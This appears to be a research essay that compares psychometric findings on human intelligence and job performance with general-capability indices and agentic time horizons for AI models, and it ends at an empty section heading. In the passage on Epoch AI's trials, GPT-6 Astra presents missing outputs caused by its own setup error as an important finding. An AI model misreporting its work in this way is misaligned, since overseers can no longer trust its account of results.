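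Nye and colleagues examined whether narrower abilities help predict performance beyond general ability. They found usable data on six, including processing speed (how quickly someone does easy mental tasks) and "general knowledge", by which they mean knowledge of specialised subjects. General ability alone explained 4 percent of the variance in task performance, and adding the six narrow abilities raised this to 20 percent. For training performance, the share rose from 12 to 45 percent. Specialised knowledge and processing speed contributed most, although both correlate less with general ability than verbal or mathematical skills do.

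These gains are probably overestimated. If accurate, they would contradict the long-standing view that little besides general ability matters. The calculation combines correlations from many separate studies, and in the full model general ability received a weight of −.77 for task performance, which would imply that more able people do worse work. Nye and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the abilities, and a method that accounts for it gives a weight of about zero.

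Their other analysis shows how much the result depends on the way they measure general ability. When they estimated it from what the narrow abilities have in common, rather than from separate tests, its path to training performance was .57. General ability alone would then explain about 32 percent of the variance (.57²), while the model with the narrow abilities explained 37 percent. The narrow abilities therefore add about 5 points, compared with 33 in the first analysis.

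Project A, which gave all the tests to the same soldiers, also found small gains. Adding spatial tests to the Army's usual aptitude tests raised validity by .02 for core technical proficiency and .03 for general soldiering.

Narrow abilities also predicted performance almost no better when they matched the demands of the job, as mathematical skill does for accountants (the regression weight for a match was .02). Most measures of performance may be too broad to show the benefit of a particular skill, but the result still adds to the evidence against the idea that complex jobs mainly need special talents.

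### Work that nobody checks

Conscientiousness matters more when workers have more freedom, but it is almost unrelated to ability, so employers who select for ability won't reliably get it. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review gives a validity of .51 for ability, .31 for conscientiousness, and .60 for the two together. The combined figure equals √(.51² + .31²), the value expected if the two are uncorrelated. About half of people with above-average ability will therefore be less conscientious than average.

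Ability is a poor guide to several kinds of behaviour that supervision normally controls. In Nye and colleagues' results, it correlates with withdrawal (such as lateness, absence and quitting) at .03 when supervisors or colleagues rate it and −.11 when researchers use objective records. For behaviour that harms the employer, the figures are −.07 and −.21. More able people do somewhat less harm, but this link is weaker than the one between ability and task performance. In Project A, measures of personality and interests improved the prediction of effort, discipline and fitness, and sometimes predicted them better than any ability test.

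A supervisor can make up for some of a worker's carelessness by setting deadlines and checking results. In autonomous jobs, workers have to do more of this themselves. A high ability score is good evidence that someone can learn an unsupervised job and handle its hardest parts, but weak evidence that they will work steadily and admit mistakes. A complex job with little supervision needs both ability and reliability, and the studies showing that ability scores predict performance better in more complex jobs don't separate the two.

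## Do generally capable AI models succeed more as agents, and more so on complex tasks?

Ilić and Gignac treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as mental tests. Researchers can extend this approach by treating success at agentic tasks as the counterpart of job performance. The data on models are better than the data on workers in one respect, because the same person or program can grade every model's work. But unlike a population of job applicants, the sample includes only a few dozen important models, and companies build each new one to beat the last.

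### A general factor in benchmark scores

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 percent of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The general factor accounts for 90 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in people. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in this factor.

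Much of the 90 percent reflects the models' release dates. The lowest scorer, Llama 2 70B Chat, came out in July 2023, and one of the two highest, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Models improved at nearly everything between those dates. Testing five-year-olds and adults together would also show most of the variation along one dimension.

Krakauer therefore split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks. The share was 92 percent for eight models from the year up to March 2024, 80 percent for seven models from the following six months, and 64 percent for four later models, which came out as companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from .90 to .43. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are beginning to specialise, but the evidence from only four models is weak. An analysis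 of four models can find at most three components, so the largest must capture at least a third of the variation even in random numbers, and it usually captures much more.

A larger sample gives a clearer result. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its *loading*, is above .76. By Spearman's multiplication rule, any two benchmarks should correlate at about .58 or more.

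Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens, one guess at a time, and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks, but too weakly for the two to measure the same thing. On an easy version that shows the boxes as images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 over three runs of the same test, with a standard deviation of .38, while people averaged about .96. A model can rank high on the general factor and still do badly at a simple task that takes many moves.

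Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the dominant factor may be little more than the model's size. Training a larger model on more text improves nearly all its scores together, along smooth curves that researchers call *scaling laws*. Nothing comparable happens among people, so psychologists' statistical models don't include size. Kearns fitted one of these statistical models to results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult text puzzles, and found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a language model. In an alternative statistical model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This version had no such dominant factor, fitted the data better after accounting for complexity, and predicted scores on held-out puzzles better than a method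 based on scaling laws.

Even if Kearns is right, the factor can be useful for prediction. Children's height predicts their vocabulary because both grow with age, and model size could link benchmark scores in the same way. Kearns also notes that training data sometimes contain the benchmark questions and that rewording a question can change a model's score. Leaked questions would raise a model's scores on many public tests at once, which could make the general factor look stronger without any gain in ability.

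These studies contain little evidence about agents. Krakauer's table includes SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects, but only about eight of the 39 models have a score on it, and the factor analysis excludes it. Models answer Kearns's puzzles in writing, without using tools or taking actions. The general factor shows that models that answer questions well in one field tend to do so in others, but the link to agentic work needs separate evidence.

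Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that tests of "intelligence" are closely linked to practical use. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers. Models that do better on the puzzles are not necessarily the ones people prefer, and they are not reliably better at answering questions, extracting names from text or coding. But ARC-AGI is one narrow kind of test, and a single puzzle would also be a poor way to predict how well a person does a job. An index that merges dozens of benchmarks should predict practical performance better.

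### The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well a model works as an agent by its *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, usually with the same scaffold, and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50 percent.

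Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared these horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated general capability from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, used about 60 percent of the models with a known horizon to fit a line, and tested the line on the rest. General capability explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of about .92. The fitted line is

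time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is the model's capability in the paper's units. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets a predicted horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours. Each gain of 0.19 units doubles the horizon. On the scale Epoch AI now publishes, that is about 4.5 points, which agrees with the company's own rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* that 5 points roughly matched one doubling.

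Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well than the index. Among the 18 with enough data, the median explained 62 percent of the variance. SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents, predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average horizon would have. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their results may be largely due to chance. The pattern resembles the finding in humans that aptitudes chosen to suit a job predict performance no better than general ability.

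The line has also held up for newer models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166, for which the 2025 formula predicts a horizon of about 36 hours. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The match is closer than we should expect, given that index scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way (for instance, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 between 159 and 166), and 3 points would move the prediction to 23 or 57 hours. Both the index and METR's set of tasks have also changed since 2025.

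General cognitive ability explains only about 5 to 26 percent of the variance in people's job performance. The figure for AI models is 85 percent, partly because they vary far more than the applicants for any job. The ten best models are within about 0.2 units of one another, so their scores have roughly a sixth of the spread of the 17 notable models that Ho and colleagues list. If the errors of prediction stay the same size, the formula for range restriction from the human studies implies that the variance explained among those ten falls from 85 percent to about 14 percent, and the correlation from .92 to .37, which is within the range of estimates for people. The index can therefore separate this year's models from those of two years ago very reliably, but it is a much weaker guide to which of this year's best models will do better as an agent.

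Errors in the horizons make that choice even harder. METR (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. That drop equals about 3 points on the index, more than the 2 points between the top two models in Lee's comparison. Individual models can also deviate from the line. Epoch AI's analysis predicted 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the news site Aigazine, but METR measured 4.8 (with a margin of error from 1.8 to 20).

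The index and the horizon also overlap in content. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, lists five clusters of benchmarks in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI did not include METR's tasks in the index at launch, but an index that contains agent tests will predict other agent tests more easily than a set of exam questions would. This is like adding a few work samples to a human ability test before checking how well it predicts job performance.

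Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. This result is harder to explain as overlap or as a shared upward trend. Two measures that both rise over time need not speed up in the same year. However, the sizes and dates differ, and a change in how companies trained their models could have sped up both without one depending on the other.

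### Paid and professional work

Benchmarks of agentic tasks usually have answers that a program can check, unlike much paid work. Several tests from late 2026 come closer to what an employer would want.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Fourteen specialist firms helped write the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, and it is also one of the two top models on the Epoch index. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7 percent. Lee puts these two models 4 index points apart. Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, a difference that success rates don't measure. Coding seems to be a partly separate skill, since GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable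 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, this was a pilot with a single task. People also did part of the work, so the result is better evidence of a stronger model's value as an assistant than of its success as an unsupervised agent.

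In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Both were also at or near the top of the index at the time, so the two measures roughly matched on which models were best.

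Even at a score of 65 percent, every task remained unfinished. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have met the easier requirements first. One task had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

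In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and again found that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two newest models, which lead the index. The best and worst models therefore did equally badly when measured by finished tasks, though partial credit could still separate them. Employers who need finished work would benefit little from a stronger model until it met the standard, and then they would benefit a lot.

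### Do longer tasks widen the gap?

The research on job complexity suggests that a more capable model's lead should grow on harder tasks. A simple calculation seems to support this. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Then

chance of success = *pⁿ*.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. Raising the per-step success rate to 99.9 percent increases the completion rate to 90 percent. The table compares agents with these two per-step success rates on tasks of different lengths.

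| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | about 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

A difference in success rate of less than one percentage point per step, which a short benchmark would hardly detect, becomes a difference of 54 points over 100 steps. By 5,000 steps the gap has nearly closed, because both agents nearly always fail. The better agent's lead is largest on tasks that it can usually complete and the weaker one usually can't.

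The calculation leaves out an agent's ability to fix its mistakes, for example after running its code and seeing an error message. If the 99 percent agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an unfixed error. It then completes the 100-step task about 90 percent of the time, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. METR's researchers attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

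Games show how much it can matter whether an agent can recover from mistakes. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Winning takes a long series of decisions, but a player can survive many poor ones.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes occur at random, one step at a time, but many failures come from a single misunderstanding at the start. Suppose an agent misreads three tasks in ten and otherwise gets 99.9 percent of steps right. It completes 69 percent of 10-step tasks and 63 percent of 100-step tasks, so length makes little difference. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen. If length alone caused failure, it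 should have succeeded less often on the longer tasks. Each group had few tasks, so some of this difference is probably chance, but the result suggests that how long a task takes a person is only a rough measure of how hard it is for a model.

METR's curves differ from the compounding model. In their simplest version, the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80 percent chance of success on a 15-minute task, and a model with a four-hour horizon has a 94 percent chance. On a two-hour task the chances are 33 and 67 percent, and on a 32-hour task they are 3 and 11 percent. The gap in percentage points again widens and then narrows, but the stronger model's odds of success are four times as high at every length. Whether its advantage grows with task length therefore depends on which measure is used.

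A fair test would use the same kind of interaction that Hambrick and colleagues used to ask whether the advantage of ability fades with experience:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × capability − *c* × ln(length) + *d* × capability × ln(length).

If *d* is zero, capability helps by the same amount at every task length. If *d* is positive, success falls off more slowly with task length for more capable models. That would be the closest equivalent among AI models to the finding that human ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. METR fits a separate curve to each model, so its data could show whether the curves flatten as capability rises.

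Errors in the task lengths could give a false positive, though. METR's horizons depend on how long each task takes a person, which is often uncertain. According to METR, this noise probably makes the 50 percent horizons of the most capable models too long and their 80 percent horizons too short. Both effects make a strong model's curve look flatter than it is. METR thinks correcting for the noise might shorten the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

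Dhar and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves of success against difficulty, because two models with the same average score can fail at opposite ends of the scale. Benchmarks measure models against a fixed standard, so when all the models pass or all fail, general capability can't predict differences in success, however much it matters for the work. Psychologists rarely face this problem because supervisors tend to rate workers relative to others in the same job, which spreads out the ratings in simple and complex jobs alike. If a study tested the same models on short and long benchmark tasks, it would therefore find the highest correlation between general capability and success at the task length that best separated the models.

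### Tasks without a checkable answer

Length is only one part of what makes a job complex, and Gottfredson gives more weight to ambiguous or incomplete information. On that kind of complexity, the evidence on AI models points against the analogy with human intelligence, or at least doesn't yet support it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that depend more on judgement. Horizons on the tasks with checkable answers kept growing, and Faisal reports that they now double about every 3.6 months. The models lagged behind people on the judgement tasks, two of which Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged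 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

None of the designs was useful, so we can't tell from that task whether more capable models do better. It does show that capability on checkable tasks doesn't yet carry over to open ones. Training may explain why. Companies improve their models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. If so, the gap between checkable and open tasks comes from what companies can train for, and it may close if they find a way to reward good judgement.

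Hong and colleagues saw the same divide at Epoch AI. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a house style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still made a cluttered chart where the company's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A failed test would have exposed a similar mistake in a program, but nothing in the experiment showed that the setup was wrong. An agent has to notice an error to recover from it, and open-ended work often lacks signals like a failed test.

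More capable models may still have an advantage on open tasks that these tests can't yet measure. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

The strongest evidence against extending the index to ordinary work comes from AI companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80 percent success, the index estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

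A constant factor of 33 would not weaken the correlation, because it would shorten every model's horizon in the same proportion. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the index implied. If that continues, each index point will bring a smaller gain on messy internal work than on METR's tasks, the opposite of what research on people in complex jobs suggests. The trend covers only four months, and the two companies' internal tasks may differ from METR's in ways other than openness, such as how strictly staff judge the results.

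## Can differences between people predict what happens when an AI system is made more capable?

Personnel psychologists test many workers at about the same time and ask whether the higher scorers do better work. An AI company planning a stronger model wants to know whether raising general capability will also raise success at agentic tasks. Evidence about differences between people doesn't settle that question, because a pattern across people can weaken, vanish or reverse when the same people change over time, or across generations.

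### Comparing people and following one person

A forecast of how one person will change can get the direction wrong if it is based on comparing different people. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give two examples in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. People with higher childhood IQs tend to drink more alcohol as adults, but drinking lowers a person's test performance. People who answer quickly also tend to answer accurately, although anyone who hurries makes more mistakes.

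The general factor also looks much weaker within one person than between people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults take nine tests of mental speed and memory on about 100 days over six months. If a good day for one skill were a good day for all of them, each person's daily scores would show a strong general factor. Instead, the factor was much weaker than the one found between people, and the pattern of correlations varied from person to person. Kievit and colleagues describe simulations in which a single factor can adequately capture the differences between people even when every simulated person varies over time along two, three or four separate dimensions.

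The 100 days of practice also changed what some of the tests measured. Before practice, the working memory tests correlated at .82 to .96 with a separate paper test of reasoning. Afterwards the correlations were .50 to .68, though the drop was statistically significant in only two of the three versions. As Krakauer points out, AI companies tune their models to well-known benchmarks. This may make the benchmarks poorer guides to general capability in the same way.

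### Rising test scores across generations

Successive AI models are more like generations of people than like one person practising, and psychologists have a century of data on generations. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combines 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 0.28 points a year overall, faster on abstract reasoning (0.41) than on acquired knowledge (0.21), and the gains have slowed in recent decades.

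At .28 IQ points a year, the total gain over that period is about 29 points, or nearly two standard deviations. The forecasting rule from the human studies, with a correlation of .31, would predict a gain of .6 standard deviations in job performance. But the rule compares workers who took the same test in the same period, so it gives no reason to expect that gain. In Scientific American's *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn asked, "How can our recent ancestors have been so unintelligent compared with ourselves?"

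In *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007), a reply to Flynn, Gottfredson writes that all mental tests measure mostly the general factor, whatever their content. But a large rise in scores over time need not be mostly a rise in that factor, because the factor describes differences among people tested together. Scores can also rise because of something that hardly varies within a generation, such as a kind of schooling that everyone receives.

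Psychologists have tested whether the rise in IQ scores across generations is a rise in the general factor by comparing the gains on different subtests. If only the general factor had risen, each subtest's gain would be proportional to its loading (its correlation with the factor). Three subtests with loadings of .8, .7 and .5 might gain 8, 7 and 5 points, and the correlation between loadings and gains would be 1. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) pooled 11 such comparisons, covering 16,663 people, and found a correlation of −.38, so the subtests that best reflect the general factor tended to gain less.

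*Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* shows that this method gives inaccurate information about the general factor when researchers apply it to single test questions, though te Nijenhuis and van der Flier applied it to whole subtests. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, took a different approach with 1,187 children from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. They first assumed that all gains came through the general factor, then let the subtests depart from that assumption one at a time. The first model gave a gain of 3.1 points per decade, close to the usual figure, but it fell well short of the conventional standard on three of four measures of fit. Eight of the 11 subtests departed from the assumption. Vocabulary gained about 3 points per decade less than the general factor implied, and a test of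 quick symbol copying gained about 3 points more.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen called the gains "hollow" because they weren't larger on the subtests with higher loadings on the general factor. In response, *The g beyond Spearman's g* (Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen, 2014) compared healthy people with people affected by iodine deficiency, prenatal exposure to cocaine or alcohol, or traumatic brain injury. These conditions substantially lower test scores, but the size of the loss on each subtest had an average correlation of 0.00 with that subtest's loading. If damage can be serious without following the loadings, gains that don't follow them can matter too, and Giangrande and colleagues agree that they can.

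Old and new scores also may not mean the same thing. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined gains on five intelligence tests. They found that some subtests lacked *measurement invariance*, meaning that people with the same underlying ability had different expected scores depending on their generation. Researchers therefore can't read all of the gains as gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

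The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the same assumption about AI models, because its formula gives each benchmark one difficulty that applies to all models. If newer models have seen more material resembling a benchmark, they will score higher on it than older models of equal ability. Using dozens of benchmarks limits the effect of any one of them on the index, but it can't remove the problem if companies prepare for many of them at once.

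Average scores and the strength of the general factor can also move in opposite directions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while correlations between tests weakened, possibly because people had become more specialised. Krakauer suspects that recent AI models are specialising too, which could weaken their general factor even as they improve on every test.

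### What schooling changes

Education is a closer parallel to making a system more capable than differences between people are, because it changes people. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 615,812 people. They used only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able pupils to stay longer. One study examined a reform in which Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities. Men in the affected areas later scored about 3.7 IQ points higher for each extra year.

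Across all the studies, the gain was about 1 to 5 points per year of education. The lowest estimates come from studies that compared adults while controlling for an earlier intelligence test, and some of these studies concern university education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that this design has a serious weakness and that university may have a smaller effect than estimated, or none. Studies of school-age children are stronger evidence that education raises scores.

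It is less clear whether schooling raises general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had data on 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and who took ten tests at about 70. They compared three accounts, in which schooling is linked to later scores through the general factor, through both the factor and particular skills, or through particular skills only. The account with particular skills only fitted best. Schooling had its strongest direct link with a test of memory for stories, and no detectable link with three other tests.

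The advantage over the mixed account was small in one of their checks, and a single childhood test captures only part of early ability. The participants were also about 70, so any general benefit could have faded over five decades. te Nijenhuis, van der Boor and colleagues (2019), in *Do schooling gains yield anomalous Jensen effects?*, found a similar pattern across 12 studies with 60,993 people. Gains from schooling on each subtest correlated at only .13 with the subtests' loadings on the general factor.

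Schooling may still improve a broad range of abilities. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that, among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, extra months of school raised working memory, acquired knowledge and abstract reasoning. Schooling could have raised the general factor or improved several abilities separately, and either could make children better at later work.

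Personnel psychologists have shown that people with higher IQ scores tend to work better, but this doesn't show that raising someone's score will make that person work better. The analogy with AI depends most on this second claim, where the human evidence has a gap. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their job performance or health.

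### Release date as a common cause

A similar problem arises with AI models because newer ones improve at many things at once. The table below gives invented coding and writing scores, in that order, for four models released in each of three years.

| Release year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35, 35 | 35, 25 | 25, 35 | 25, 25 |
| Year 2 | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
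| Year 3 | 75, 75 | 75, 65 | 65, 75 | 65, 65 |

Across all 12 models, coding and writing scores correlate at .91, and a single factor accounts for 96 percent of the variation. Within any one year the correlation is exactly zero, so a company choosing among the year 3 models could not use their coding scores to predict their writing scores. But someone in year 2 who expected the next models to be better at both would have been right.

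One equation separates the two comparisons:

writing = *a* + *w* × (coding − average coding that year) + *b* × (average coding that year).

The coefficient *w* measures how much better stronger coders are at writing among models released together, and *b* measures how much average writing improves as average coding improves over time. In the table, *w* is 0 and *b* is 1. The Louisville children show nearly the opposite. Children with larger vocabularies tend to do better on other tests, so *w* is positive, but vocabulary scores did not rise significantly over the decades when most other scores did. Forecasting the next generation of AI models requires *b*, but studies of job applicants estimate something like *w*.

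Unlike the invented models in the table, real models released close together had benchmark scores that still correlated, on average, within each release period Krakauer examined. Some of the general factor therefore remains when models from the same period are compared. But these periods last from about six months to four years, and models improved within them, which may explain some of the correlation. Scores on short programming problems and hard general-knowledge questions came close to the invented case, correlating at only .04, but few models had scores on both, so this result may not hold up.

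Release date is a proxy for the things companies change over time, above all the amount of computation they use in training. According to Kearns, this amount grew tenfold every five years until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since. A common cause like this can make two abilities rise together even if neither helps the other.

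### What a correlation leaves out

The size of a correlation also depends on which models it includes. If progress in the invented table had been half as fast, with yearly averages of 40, 50 and 60, the correlation would be .73 instead of .91, even though models released in the same year would differ just as much. Range restriction also lowers correlations in studies of people. Kaufman (2012) cites Jensen's median correlation of about .50 between IQ and educational outcomes, and notes that it is higher at lower levels of education, before selection has narrowed the range of pupils.

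A correlation doesn't measure the level of success either. If every model in the table scored 20 points lower on writing, the correlation would still be .91, but the weakest would score only 5. Supervisors' ratings can also miss the level, because they mostly compare workers with one another. If everyone in a firm gained 10 IQ points overnight, the work might improve a great deal, but the ratings might barely change, and the test's validity would stay the same.

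The forecasting rule for people also assumes that performance rises with ability in a straight line. This seems roughly true within the human range. W. M. Coward and Paul Sackett looked for curved relationships in the Employment Service's data in 1990 and found them about as often as expected by chance. The data therefore show little sign of a threshold above which more ability stops helping workers.

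We can infer little from that evidence about performance far outside the range of human scores. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average. If the 38,620 people in Hunter's studies had been a random sample of the workforce, only about 50 would have scored that high. With a correlation of .50, the rule predicts that someone six standard deviations above average in ability would be three above average in job performance, but nobody has checked such a prediction. Some jobs also limit how much performance can improve. A clerk who already copies every form correctly can't make fewer mistakes, though a more able clerk might work faster.

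The schooling studies show how badly linear extrapolation can fail. In studies that compared children on either side of the age cutoff for starting school, one extra year of school raised scores by about 5.2 points. Twelve years at that rate would add 63 points, more than four standard deviations. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit to shrink with more education but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

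The human data therefore can't justify extending the line to an AI model that exceeds people on many tests, because such a model is outside the range that psychologists studied and is a different kind of system. The relation between index scores and time horizons is better evidence about AI. It covers models that exist, and it continued to hold for models released after Ho and colleagues fitted it. Its extrapolations can also be tested each time a new model comes out.

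### Scaling up as an experiment

A defender of the analogy can answer that AI researchers can run experiments, which are better evidence than correlations. They can build a larger model, train it on more data and measure the effect. An able pupil may choose to stay at school, but a model doesn't choose its training, so the researchers know that their changes produced the improvement. Psychologists can't raise a randomly chosen adult's general ability by two standard deviations and then observe that person at work.

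Scaling laws are strong evidence for this effect. When researchers increase training data and computation in step with a model's size, its error in predicting the next word of a text falls, in the simplest form, as

prediction error = *c* × size<sup>−*k*</sup>.

Each tenfold increase in a model's size removes the same proportion of the remaining error. If *k* were .1, for example, a model ten times larger would have 79 percent of the original error, and one a hundred times larger would have 63 percent. Kearns also cites 2019 research in which larger models seemed to improve at a wide range of language tasks, although their developers had trained them only to predict text.

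This reply makes the human evidence largely unnecessary. If scaling up has repeatedly improved AI agents, a company can expect the next increase to help without using data on job applicants. The forecast also doesn't depend on whether general capability causes agentic success or scale causes both.

The distinction matters when a company tries to raise general capability in some other way. If it trains a model on questions that resemble exam benchmarks, the model's scores may rise without any change in its success as an agent, much as 100 days of practice weakened the link between memory tests and reasoning. A company could also train a model directly on agentic tasks and make it a better agent while its scores in other fields stayed the same.

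Companies usually make several of these changes at once, such as to size, data, training method and scaffold, so comparing a new commercial model with the last one shows only their combined effect. The original scaling results were also about predicting text similar to the training data, which is very different from succeeding at a task that takes an agent many hours. They show that scale causes some improvement, but not how much of an agent's progress comes from scale.

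A better experiment would train models of different sizes with the same data and methods, then give each one the same scaffold and a set of agentic tasks that its developers hadn't used in training. Other models of equal size would get extra training, some on exam-style questions and some on agentic tasks. If success on the new tasks rose with size and general capability, but not after extra exam practice, the index would be a useful sign of progress but a poor target for training. If success rose mainly after agentic training, progress among commercial agents would come more from that training than from general capability. Testing the claim about complex jobs would also require tasks that vary in length and in how much judgement they need, with people grading the open-ended ones.

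Researchers could get part of the answer from existing models by adapting the method that Giangrande and colleagues used on the Louisville children. They would replace birth dates with release dates and subtests with benchmarks, then check whether newer models do better at agentic tasks than their general capability predicts. If they do, that would point to agent-specific training, better preparation for the tests or some other change that the measure of general capability misses. The analysis would need scores for old and new models on the same agentic tasks, so researchers would have to test many older models on tasks created after their release.

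## Which conditions of human work are missing for AI agents?

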